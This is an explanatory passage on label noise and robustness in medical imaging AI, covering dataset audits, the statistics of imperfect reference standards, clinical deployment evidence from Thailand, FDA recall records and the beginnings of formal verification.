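All three types of network tested by Maron and colleagues gave unstable answers under both artificial and natural changes. A network that fails under mild, plausible artificial noise therefore probably has a weakness that matters in practice. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence of safety, because the test may not include the kinds of fault that occur in real use.

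Repeated images of the same patient are a more direct test, and researchers have begun to use them on commercial products. The ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions* contains data from a study of two commercially available networks, with 117 series of five images taken one after another, showing 116 lesions on 66 patients. Because a lesion does not change between successive photographs, any difference between a network's answers within a series must come from the images. *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, by Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, used the same approach to test a network already certified in Europe as a medical device.

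Even this method can miss errors. If a dirty lens or a wrong camera setting affects all five photographs in the same way, a network can give the same wrong answer five times and appear consistent.

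## Audits of medical datasets and the effect of wrong test labels

Developers often take their test labels from the same archive as their training labels. Auditors check an archive by comparing a sample of its labels with a more reliable source. Their estimates of the error rate depend heavily on that source and on how they interpret each label.

### Re-reading public X-rays

The NIH's ChestXray14 dataset contains 112,120 chest X-rays with labels that software extracted from written reports. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, re-read 50 images for each label and checked whether the labelled finding was visible, using two rules. The permissive rule accepted any label that the image could plausibly support, and the stricter one was closer to normal clinical practice. The table shows the share of labels judged correct, next to the figures the dataset's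 creators published.

| Label | Permissive rule | Clinical rule | Dataset's creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% | 100% |
| Fluid around the lung | 74% | 70% | 93% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 50% | 66% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Lung scarring (fibrosis) | 46% | 26% | – |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% | – |
| Normal | 76% | 62% | 87% |

The creators had measured how well their software read reports, but on a different collection. A radiologist who writes only "no change compared to previous" leaves out findings that are plainly visible, so even software that read reports perfectly would produce a wrong label. The software also made mistakes. Emphysema is a lung disease, but 86% of the images labeled emphysema showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin.

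The pneumothorax labels look accurate but are of little use for training. In 80% of the images with this label, the patient already had a chest drain, and the lung often no longer looked collapsed. A network could score well by recognising drains and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct.

The reference standard was a single radiologist's reading, and with 50 images per label the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points either way. The public images also have far fewer shades of grey than the originals, so it was often impossible to see anything behind the heart. The radiologists who wrote the reports had better images and knew, for example, whether the patient had a fever. Some of the "wrong" labels may therefore be right about the patient, although a network given only the image could not learn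 them.

Oakden-Rayner also re-read 714 cases from MURA, a collection of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays that radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal" during their ordinary work. The radiologists had marked 92% of fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. The MURA team suggested privately that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean "normal for the patient's age". The team had earlier checked 100 cases labelled abnormal and found joint disease among them, which gave the impression that the labels covered it, but this check could not reveal diseased cases labelled normal.

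### Two sets of labels for the same images

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) later had radiologists review about 30,000 of the NIH images for cloudy areas that might indicate pneumonia. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues, 2022) compared the radiologists' labels with the original NIH labels on 26,684 images.

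| NIH label | Images | RSNA radiologists found a pneumonia-like opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 808 | 367 (45%) |
| Consolidation or infiltration, without pneumonia | 12,539 | 3,988 (32%) |
| Other diseases only | 6,668 | 1,101 (17%) |
| No finding | 6,669 | 556 (8%) |

The error rate calculated from these figures depends on whether consolidation and infiltration count as pneumonia-like, because these opacities may or may not come from pneumonia. The two sets of labels conflict on 40% of the images if both count and on 23% if neither does.

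Bernhardt and colleagues avoided the choice when they built NoisyCXR, a dataset for testing ways to find wrong labels. They treated the RSNA labels as correct and kept the 2,098 conflicts in the other three rows. In the consolidation and infiltration row, they flipped 10% of the RSNA labels at random. NoisyCXR therefore has a noise rate of 12.6%, but more than a third of its errors are artificial. The real conflicts may not all be errors, since pneumonia is a diagnosis and an opacity is only an appearance on the X-ray.

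### Audits since 2023

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists reviewed 120 images from each of two collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which were labelled by the same software. They agreed with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels, and with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels. Among the CheXpert labels, they agreed most often with "No finding" (75% and 85%). One of them agreed with only 3 of the 20 lung cancer labels in MIMIC-CXR. The sample had equal numbers of each of six labels, so difficult labels count for more in the overall averages than they would in the full collections.

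For 64 of the 70 CheXpert images on which at least one radiologist rejected the label, the original report supported the radiologist's alternative. According to one report, there was nothing "to suggest pneumonia", but the software recorded pneumonia. This suggests that the software was the main source of errors, whereas Oakden-Rayner suspected incomplete reports in the NIH collection. A better language model can correct misread reports but cannot recover findings that nobody wrote down. The NIH reports are not public, so outsiders cannot check which problem caused the errors in that collection.

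Skin image datasets have similar problems. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) had dermatologists confirm irrelevant images, near-duplicates and label errors in six datasets used for testing. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) ran a larger audit of Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs whose 114 diagnoses come from captions in online skin atlases. Among other things, 933 crowd workers screened for medical knowledge judged whether each label was clearly wrong. After a statistical model weighted the answers by each worker's reliability, 32% of the labels counted as errors.

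That estimate comes from crowd workers who judged photographs without biopsies. They flagged only labels they thought were *clearly* wrong, so they may have missed subtle errors, but they may also have rejected correct diagnoses of unusual-looking disease. The audit's finding that 21% of the images were near-duplicates is more secure, because people agreed on it much more. Duplicates can also hide label noise. If a photograph appears in both the training set and the test set with the same wrong label, a network that memorises the mistake is scored as correct.

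Some medical datasets are less noisy. *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework* describes a review in which two pathologists re-read 1,555 images of stomach tissue. Their agreement with the original labels was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Identifying a tissue type under a microscope is probably easier than recognising pneumonia from a faint shadow.

### Labels with the same name and different meanings

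Two datasets can define the same finding differently, as with the hiatal hernias described earlier. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, compared the lists of findings used by CheXpert, ChestXray14 and one company's commercial classifier, and found that they overlapped by less than half. A hospital that tests the company's product on a public dataset must therefore decide which of the product's outputs correspond to which labels. That decision alone can nearly double the apparent error rate, as the NIH and RSNA comparison shows.

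Abdalla and Fine also examined the CheXpert test set, in which eight radiologists labelled 500 images. The official label is the majority vote of five of them chosen at random, according to *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2026). Eight radiologists can form 56 different panels of five. If they split four to four on an image, half of the panels vote "present". If they split five to three, 10 of the 56 panels still side with the minority. Abdalla and Fine simulated such alternative panels to measure how much the official labels depend on which radiologists vote. They did not look at the images, so their results measure only how consistent the labels are, and even a unanimous panel could still be wrong.

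Unstable labels also make good doctors look bad. If doctors are evenly divided on a case, an excellent doctor agrees with the official label only about half the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* concludes that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than a random labeller.

### How wrong test labels make a perfect classifier look poor

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 1%, or 100, are sick, and 2% of the test labels are flipped at random. Two sick people get the label "healthy", and 198 healthy people get the label "sick", so 67% of the 296 people labelled sick are healthy. A perfect classifier flags only the 98 people in this group who are really sick, so its measured sensitivity is 98/296, or 33%.

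The effect of wrong test labels depends on how common the disease is. The table shows the results of a perfect classifier when 2% of the test labels are flipped.

| Share of people who are sick | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 33% | 99.98% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 99.998% |

Wrong labels also make classifiers harder to tell apart. At 1% prevalence, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% has a measured sensitivity of about 30%, three points below that of a perfect classifier. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, since the perfect classifier scores 98% and a program that calls everyone healthy scores 97%.

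### When the network and the labels share mistakes

Measured accuracy can also be too high. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are sick, and the doctors who label the test set always miss the 60 who have an unusual form of the disease. A network that makes the same mistake flags only the other 140 and gets a perfect score, although its true sensitivity is 70%. A network that finds all 200 appears to raise 60 false alarms, so its measured accuracy is 94%. A hospital that trusts these labels would choose the network that misses more disease.

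Oakden-Rayner calls this silent failure, and the skin and dental studies described earlier measured it directly. It can affect some groups of patients more than others. Wei and colleagues cite research showing that doctors underdiagnose heart disease more often in women. A network that repeats this pattern would look accurate when tested against the same doctors' labels.

Bernhardt and colleagues produced such a reversal with small everyday pictures in ten classes. They compared a network trained by Co-teaching with one that had first learned from unlabelled pictures (self-supervised training). In each experiment, 40% of the training labels and 40% of the test labels were wrong. The last column gives the score calculated for each network if its errors were unrelated to the label errors, in which case a correct answer would match the label 60% of the time and a wrong answer 4.4% of the time.

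| Label noise | Network | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Co-teaching | 73.3% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Symmetric | Self-supervised | 80.2% | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| Dependent on the image | Co-teaching | 69.9% | 45.9% | 43.3% |
| Dependent on the image | Self-supervised | 65.8% | 46.5% | 41.0% |

Symmetric noise lowered both scores by the expected amount and left the better network ahead. Under image-dependent noise, the worse network scored higher because it had learned more of the label errors. It gained 5.5 points from these errors, while the better network gained 2.6. The researchers had deliberately given the worse network weaker protection against memorisation, so the experiment shows that the ranking can reverse but not how often it does.

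### Correcting for an imperfect reference standard

If the flips are random and their rate is known, the true sensitivity can be recovered. In a group of *N* people of whom *k* are sick, a flip rate of 2% produces 0.98*k* + 0.02(*N* − *k*) "sick" labels. If *L* is the number of such labels, then

*k* = (*L* − 0.02*N*)/0.96.

In the screening example, 296 of the 10,000 people are labeled "sick", and the formula gives *k* = 100 people who are actually sick. The imperfect classifier flags 575 people, of whom about 88.3 are labeled "sick", and the same formula gives 80 who are actually sick. The classifier's sensitivity is therefore 80/100, or 80%, which is the correct value. For class-dependent noise, the formula becomes *k* = (*L* − *bN*)/(1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are again the error rates for sick and healthy people.

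The correction needs a precise estimate of the noise rate when the disease is rare. If the hospital assumed that 1.5% of the labels were flipped instead of 2%, it would calculate a sensitivity of 55%. If it assumed 2.5%, it would get 161%, which is impossible.

The formula also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, the labels are wrong equally often whether or not the network is wrong. Shared mistakes violate this assumption. In the example with 200 sick patients, the labels miss 30% of the disease. For the network that repeats the doctors' habit, the formula turns 140 correct alarms into 200 and reports a sensitivity of 100%. This is clearly wrong, because the network flagged only 140 people. If it had also raised 80 false alarms, it would have flagged 220 people, and 200 correct alarms would have looked plausible.

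Without the assumption, the data give only a range for a network's sensitivity. Suppose another network flags 120 of the 140 patients labelled sick and 100 of the 860 labelled healthy. The 860 include the 60 sick patients who were wrongly labelled healthy, and the network may have flagged anywhere from none to all of them. Its true sensitivity is therefore between 60% and 90%, while the usual correction would give 86%. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) works out such ranges for reference standards whose error rates are known at least approximately, and shows how further assumptions about shared errors narrow them.

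Combining several imperfect tests does not remove the problem. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) compared several methods for doing this, including latent class models, which estimate every test's error rates from the pattern of agreement between the tests. The simplest of these models also assume independent errors, so if two tests miss the same patients, their agreement can lead the models to overestimate both tests' accuracy.

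### Why checking only the disagreements is unfair

Auditors with little time often re-check only the cases where the network and the label disagree, which finds errors efficiently. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied ImageNet-Hard, a set of everyday pictures chosen because they are difficult for image models. Of the pictures that could be matched with an independent set of labels, 32% had no correct label. But re-checking only the disagreements can raise the network's score and cannot lower it, because it removes errors that count against the network and leaves in place the errors that the network and the label share. Statisticians call a version of this practice discrepant analysis, one of the methods that Subtil and colleagues examined.

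The recent paper *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* included a check on this bias. Three epidemiologists re-scored 84 images for the parasite, which causes Chagas disease, without knowing the labels or the network's answers. They sided with the network on 6 of its 11 apparent false alarms and 3 of its 33 apparent misses. On the other 40 images, the network and the label agreed. The panel confirmed all 20 labeled as having the parasite but only 15 of the 20 labeled as free of it.

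The five exceptions among the 40 controls suggest that the panel and the labels used different criteria, though the paper treats the controls as evidence that they used the same ones. If the panel was right, the network and the label had both missed a parasite in a quarter of the 20 supposedly clear images, though with so few images the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 49%. If the panel was just more inclined to report parasites, its support for the network's six "false alarms" is also less convincing.

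### Choosing which labels to check first

Experts can rarely re-check a whole archive, so Bernhardt and colleagues developed a method for spending a fixed number of readings. They first train a network, the selector, on the noisy labels. For each case, it calculates two numbers from the selector's predicted probabilities:

1. Noisiness is the cross-entropy penalty described earlier, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the selector gives to the current label.
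2. Ambiguity is the entropy of the prediction, −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over the possible diagnoses. It is high when the selector is undecided.

The priority of a case is its noisiness minus its ambiguity. The table applies this to three lesions, using natural logarithms.

| Selector's probability of melanoma | Current label | Noisiness | Ambiguity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Mole | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
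| 60% | Mole | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 95% | Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Experts then take turns reading the highest-ranked case until one diagnosis has more votes than any other, counting the original label as a vote. If the label is clearly wrong, the first reader produces a tie and the second breaks it, so the correction takes two readings. A borderline case may take many more, so the method ranks it lower. After each round, the selector can be retrained on the corrected labels and used to rank the remaining cases again.

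Subtracting ambiguity made less difference on NoisyCXR than on everyday pictures, which Bernhardt and colleagues suspected was because NoisyCXR has only two labels. The algebra supports this explanation. With two labels, the priority simplifies to (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/*q*), which always rises as *q* falls below 50%, so subtracting ambiguity never changes the order of the labels that are probably wrong according to the selector.

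In simulations on NoisyCXR, using an ordinary selector to choose which labels to recheck raised the share of correct labels from 87.4% to 90% with a third of the readings that random checking needed. Across their experiments, Bernhardt and colleagues report reductions of up to fourfold. The threefold reduction covers only the easiest part of the work, because reaching 90% meant fixing about a fifth of the errors. The simulated readers also made independent mistakes, and many of the label errors were random flips, which are probably easier to find than mistakes that many doctors share.

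Real errors in Fitzpatrick17k were much harder to detect. Gröger and colleagues tested three automatic detectors, and two of them had an AUC of 0.48 for separating wrong labels from correct ones, slightly worse than chance. The best reached 0.58. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks wrong labels near the top of the list, was 39%, compared with 32% for a random order. The dataset averages about 145 images per diagnosis, so a detector has few examples of each disease to learn from. A hospital should therefore test a detector on a small sample of its own data before relying on it to save time.

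Relabelling helps both training and testing. On the everyday pictures, making 30% of the training labels wrong lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 73.6% to 64.1%. Re-checking about a third of the images raised it to between 68% and 71%, depending on which selector chose them. In the test that had ranked the two networks in the wrong order, relabelling 10% of the test images brought them level, and relabelling 20% put the better one clearly ahead. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test set first. They also advise training the selector only on the test set and never including it among the networks being evaluated, because its mistakes influence which labels get corrected.

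Which cases an expert should check depends on whether the labels are for training or testing. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) use a small set of expert-checked images to estimate the noise rates in a large one. They then adjust the decision point to account for the noise and automatically relabel the cases that lie safely on either side of it. The expert sees some of the borderline cases, which Bernhardt's method would leave until last. This makes sense for training, because a network learns where to draw the line from borderline cases. Bernhardt and colleagues found that a method favouring uncertain cases improved accuracy as much as their own method but corrected far fewer labels, so it would be a poor choice for cleaning a test set.

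### How many studies deal with label noise

Wei and colleagues searched four databases for medical deep-learning work on noisy labels or uncertainty, and chose their 60 papers from the 172 articles they found. The search covered only papers that mention the subject, so these numbers don't measure what share of all medical studies handle label noise. The review concludes that few mainstream medical studies do, and that the methods appear mostly in papers specifically about noisy labels.

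Even those papers do not always have reliable test labels. Some tested their methods on expert-verified labels, while others added errors to the training labels and treated the original labels as the truth. Chest X-rays and skin lesions were among the most common subjects, and the audits found many wrong labels in widely used collections of both. Wei and colleagues recommend using verified test data whenever possible, even in studies that are not mainly about label noise.

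## Evidence from clinics and the harm noise can do to patients

Ordinary clinics produce worse photographs than those developers use to train and test their networks. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google network to screen people with diabetes for retinopathy. They visited the clinics regularly over eight months to observe and interview the nurses.

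### Refused photographs in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retina specialists. Before clinics had the network, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist. They sent normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and Beede and colleagues report that the specialist's answers usually took another one to two weeks. The network could in principle return a result within ten minutes.

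The network rejected more than a fifth of the photographs because they fell below a set quality, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality images, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *From Proof of Concept to Production* notes that the ceiling lights were on in some clinics.

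Refusal is a safety measure, because blur or a dark area can hide signs of disease, but it also caused problems for patients and nurses. The clinics told patients with refused photographs to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a refused photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing pictures. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. in a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours.

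At national scale, rejected photographs could overwhelm the specialists. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If a fifth of them needed an eye examination only because the network had rejected a photograph, each of the 200 specialists would have 2,700 extra patients a year, or more than ten every working day.

During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed photographs the system had refused, together with the patients' medical records, instead of the clinic referring all of these patients automatically (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved unnecessary journeys but still took up specialists' time.

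The share of unusable photographs depends heavily on who takes them. In a study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Some of the ungradable photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains. Follow-up appointments were also less common in primary care (58% compared with 80%), so a referral does not guarantee an examination.

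### Accuracy in the same screening programme

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the network's accuracy on 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The network gave its answer immediately, and regional retina specialists then read every image as a safety check. A separate group of retina specialists set the reference standard.

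The network missed about 9 of every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease (a sensitivity of 91.4%), while the regional specialists missed about 15 (84.8%). Their false-alarm rates were nearly equal, with a specificity of 95.4% for the network and 95.5% for the specialists.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a network can work well on ordinary clinical photographs, because the researchers enrolled patients as they came in for screening. However, they excluded patients if neither eye could be photographed. They report that 31.5% of patients needed referral, but this figure combines disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how much of the specialists' workload came from refusals.

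In the 2019 study, a network reached a sensitivity of 97% on stored photographs from Thailand's national programme. Poorer images may explain part of the difference, but the two studies may also have counted different stages of disease.

### Ink marks and scale bars

Some clear images contain something that misleads the network. Surgeons often mark a suspicious lesion with violet ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a test of a network approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the pictures. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

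| Photograph | Melanomas found, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same each time, so the ink very likely caused the extra false alarms. The number of false alarms more than tripled, but the AUC fell by less than 0.05, so a hospital that looked only at the AUC could have overlooked this increase.

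The paper suggests that ink was more common in the melanoma pictures used for training, so the network learned to associate ink with melanoma. This could happen even if every training label was correct. The paper also suggests that the network might score a melanoma without ink too low. The only melanoma the network missed was unmarked, but a single case is very weak evidence.

In a follow-up, Winkler, Sies and Fink tested the scale bars that some cameras add to pictures. Four of the bars reduced the network's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flags every mole as a melanoma. A test with random speckle would probably not have revealed either weakness.

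### How a wrong label could reach a patient

Someone in the clinic can notice ink or poor lighting in an image. The effect of a wrong training label is harder to trace because the mistake may have been made years earlier in another hospital. The table separates the steps researchers have observed from those that are inferred.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A training archive labels a sick patient "healthy" | Observed in audits and comparisons with biopsies |
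| A network trained on such labels misses more disease | Observed in experiments |
| In a clinic, the network clears a sick patient because of those labels | Inferred; networks in clinics do miss disease, but for many possible reasons |
| Nobody investigates further, and the record says "healthy" | Inferred |
| A developer trains a later network on that record | Inferred |

The first step may be especially common in cancer. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes class-dependent noise as more typical of cancer datasets than symmetric noise. The last two steps also have some indirect support. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* notes that training sets often include lesions that nobody biopsied, with labels based on dermatologists' opinions or on a lack of change between visits. A wrongly cleared patient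 could enter a training set this way.

The last two steps could lead a network to clear patients who probably have the disease. In the earlier example, an archive that misses 30% of the disease raises the calculated decision point to 71%, so the network clears patients with a 60% probability of disease. Lowering the threshold can still correct this.

Now suppose the hospital biopsies only the patients the network flags and records everyone else as healthy. Every patient with a 60% probability of disease then enters the new archive as "healthy". The decision point stays at 71%, but an ideal learner trained on that archive gives these patients a score of zero, the same as patients with no risk, so no new threshold can recover them.

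Real hospitals are less closed than this because some missed patients return with symptoms and get the right diagnosis. If the hospital corrected the original record for half of the sick patients in the 60% group, that group would score 30% and a lower threshold could find them again. This works only if someone links the later diagnosis to the earlier image.

### An estimate of the harm

Hekler and colleagues compared training a network on dermatologists' votes with training it on biopsy results, which gives a rough idea of the harm at the second step. When the network's diagnoses were checked against biopsies, training on votes instead of biopsies lowered its sensitivity from 76.0% to 69.7% and its specificity from 71.9% to 59.1%. That is about 63 more missed melanomas per 1,000 melanomas and 128 more false alarms per 1,000 moles.

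These figures compare two networks. On the same lesions, the dermatologists' votes had a sensitivity of 71.8% and a specificity of 58.7%, almost the same as the network trained on those votes. A clinic that replaced the votes with that network would therefore have lost little accuracy. A network trained on better labels would have detected the 63 melanomas.

The rates do not apply to ordinary practice, mainly because the study included only biopsied lesions, half of them melanomas. In two other studies that Hekler and colleagues cite, dermatologists averaged 82% and 86.6% sensitivity, so those doctors would have missed less disease when labeling the images. However, the researchers used only photographs of at least sufficient quality, and poorer ones could make both networks perform worse.

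Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas. If the same differences held there, there would be about 6 more missed melanomas and 1,270 more false alarms. If four fifths of the moles are so obviously harmless that both networks clear them, the extra false alarms fall to about 250. Some melanomas are obvious too, so there would probably be fewer extra misses as well.

A missed melanoma can spread before anyone treats it, while a false alarm usually leads to an anxious wait and an unnecessary biopsy. Pereira and Cordeiro weighted a missed cancer as heavily as 20 false alarms. With equal numbers of melanomas and moles, the extra misses would then cause about ten times as much harm as the extra false alarms. In the clinic with 100 melanomas among 10,000 lesions, the false alarms would cause about ten times as much harm as the misses, before adjusting for obvious cases.

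The weight of 20 is a judgement, and it leaves out how false alarms affect other patients. Where specialists are as scarce as in Thailand, unnecessary examinations can delay treatment for people who are sick.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

The records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, are an obvious place to check whether wrong training labels have harmed patients. A recall in these records can mean that the manufacturer corrected a device rather than withdrew it from the market.

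Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to recall records. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, 79 of which came within a year of clearance. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for some other differences between devices.

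The term "diagnostic error" doesn't identify the cause of a failure. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes of 162 recalls. The FDA's records use 42 categories of root cause, none for training data. Several categories mention "labeling", meaning the instructions and printed labels that come with a product. Manufacturers attributed 42% of the recalls to software design and were still investigating another 23%. A company that found wrong training labels would probably also choose "software design".

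*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons for the recalls of 40 devices. The reasons include flipped images, wrong doses and scans that appeared under another patient's name. One device had low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. Wrong training labels could cause low sensitivity, but so could a badly chosen threshold or a change in the patient population.

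Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024. Problems with how people used the devices were the most common type, affecting 12 of the recalled devices. These problems were associated with about three times the risk of a recall, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no increase.

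None of the four studies attributes a recall to mislabelled training data.

### Injuries and other incidents

The FDA's incident reports do not establish such a link either. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of 943 reports, which included two deaths, both among users of a blood glucose monitor. In one case, the caller later clarified that the death was unrelated to the monitor, and in the other, nothing indicated that the monitor had played a part.

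More than 98% of those 943 reports were about fewer than five devices, mainly the glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes. Most AI devices are for radiology, so the reports provide very little information about the kind of network tested in most noise experiments.

Problems with input data are much easier to find. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 incidents. Of these, 82% involved acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Lyell, one of the researchers, says concern about biased training data has so far rested on theory and simulations. The study also found that problems with how people used the devices were more likely to harm patients than technical problems were.

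### Why a wrong label would rarely appear in the records

The lack of recorded harm is weak evidence that wrong labels are harmless. To record such a case, someone would have to discover the missed disease, connect it with the network, report it, and trace the mistake to the training data. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* notes that incidents with medical devices often go unreported because staff do not realise that a device was involved or do not know how to report the incident.

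The form makes the cause hard to record because it classifies events as malfunctions, injuries or deaths, and a network that repeats errors in its training labels is working as designed. Babic and colleagues make the same point about networks that do badly on rare diseases or in a new population. Much of the basic information is also missing. None of their 943 reports recorded where the event happened, and 73% did not record whether a health professional had made the report. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 108 were potentially related to AI and another 148 contained too little information to decide.

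A clinic can also learn very little about the labels from a single missed patient, because even the network that Hekler and colleagues trained on biopsies missed 24 of every 100 melanomas. A clinic would need about 180 confirmed melanomas for a drop in sensitivity from 76.0% to 69.7% to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. If one lesion in a hundred is a melanoma, it would have to follow up about 18,000 lesions, including those the network cleared. Even then, it would fail to detect the drop about half the time because of chance.

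To prove that labels caused the problem, the developer would have to check them, retrain the network on corrected ones and see whether the mistakes disappeared. Outsiders can rarely do this. Lin and colleagues found that 612 of 691 devices had no publicly available testing or validation data. If the developer finds the cause, it may release the corrected network as an ordinary software update. Lee and colleagues counted updates only if manufacturers had classified them as recalls.

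### What a doctor's review can catch

A doctor who reviews a network's answer can catch a mistake before it harms the patient. In a study covered by HCPLive's *Dermatologists Working with Convolutional Neural Networks Showed Improvement in Melanoma Identification*, dermatologists classified lesions better when they worked with a commercial network.

A doctor's review helps less when the doctor and the network miss the same patients. In the Thai programme, the network missed 8.6% of patients with sight-threatening disease and the specialists missed 15.2%. If their mistakes were independent and either could trigger a referral, both would miss only about 1.3% of these patients. If the specialists also missed every patient the network missed, the review would find no additional patients and the figure would be 8.6%.

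A reviewing doctor is likely to share a network's mistakes when similar doctors supplied its training labels. The network that Hekler and colleagues trained on votes was wrong about roughly 137 of the 384 test lesions. A panel that judged every lesion exactly as the original voters did would have objected to about 50 of these mistakes and agreed with the other 87. It would also have objected to about 47 correct answers, so giving the panel the final decision would have barely changed accuracy.

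The same panel would have lowered the accuracy of the network trained on biopsies from 73.8% to 65.1%. Reviewers with the same information as the original voters cannot reliably tell whether the network is wrong or they are, but a biopsy or a later examination can show which is right.

Doctors may also accept an answer that they would have rejected on their own. *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024) cites a review of 74 studies that found automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much, in healthcare and other fields. If a hospital saves work by sending doctors only the patients a network flags, no doctor will review the patients the network wrongly clears.

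## Mathematical proofs that a trained network tolerates noise

A noise test shows only how a network handles the noisy inputs tested. If one in a million noisy versions of a photograph changed a network's answer from "melanoma" to "mole", a test with 10,000 random versions would miss the problem 99% of the time. Formal verification aims to prove that no input within a stated range, tested or not, changes the answer.

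Let *f*(*x*) be the network's answer for a patient with data *x*, and let ε be the largest error allowed in each input. The network is robust for this patient if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ in which each input differs from its value in *x* by at most ε.

In words, the answer stays the same when every input is wrong by up to ε, in either direction and in any combination. A single exception, called a counterexample, disproves the statement. If the answer for *x* is correct, the patient's noise tolerance is the largest ε for which the statement holds. The proof also covers errors that shift all the inputs in the same direction, which tests with independent random errors rarely produce.

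### A proof for one hidden unit

The toy melanoma network can be rebuilt with one hidden unit. The unit calculates

*h* = max(0, 0.5 × diameter + colours − 4),

so it replaces any negative sum with zero. The output is *r* = *h* − 2, and the network answers "melanoma" if *r* is at least 0. For the lesion 8 mm wide with three colours, *h* is 3 and *r* is 1, as before.

Suppose the diameter can be wrong by up to 1 mm. Interval bounds carry the smallest and largest possible values through the network:

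1. The diameter lies between 7 and 9 mm.
2. The sum inside the hidden unit lies between 3.5 + 3 − 4 = 2.5 and 4.5 + 3 − 4 = 3.5.
3. Both values are positive, so *h* also lies between 2.5 and 3.5.
4. The output *r* lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

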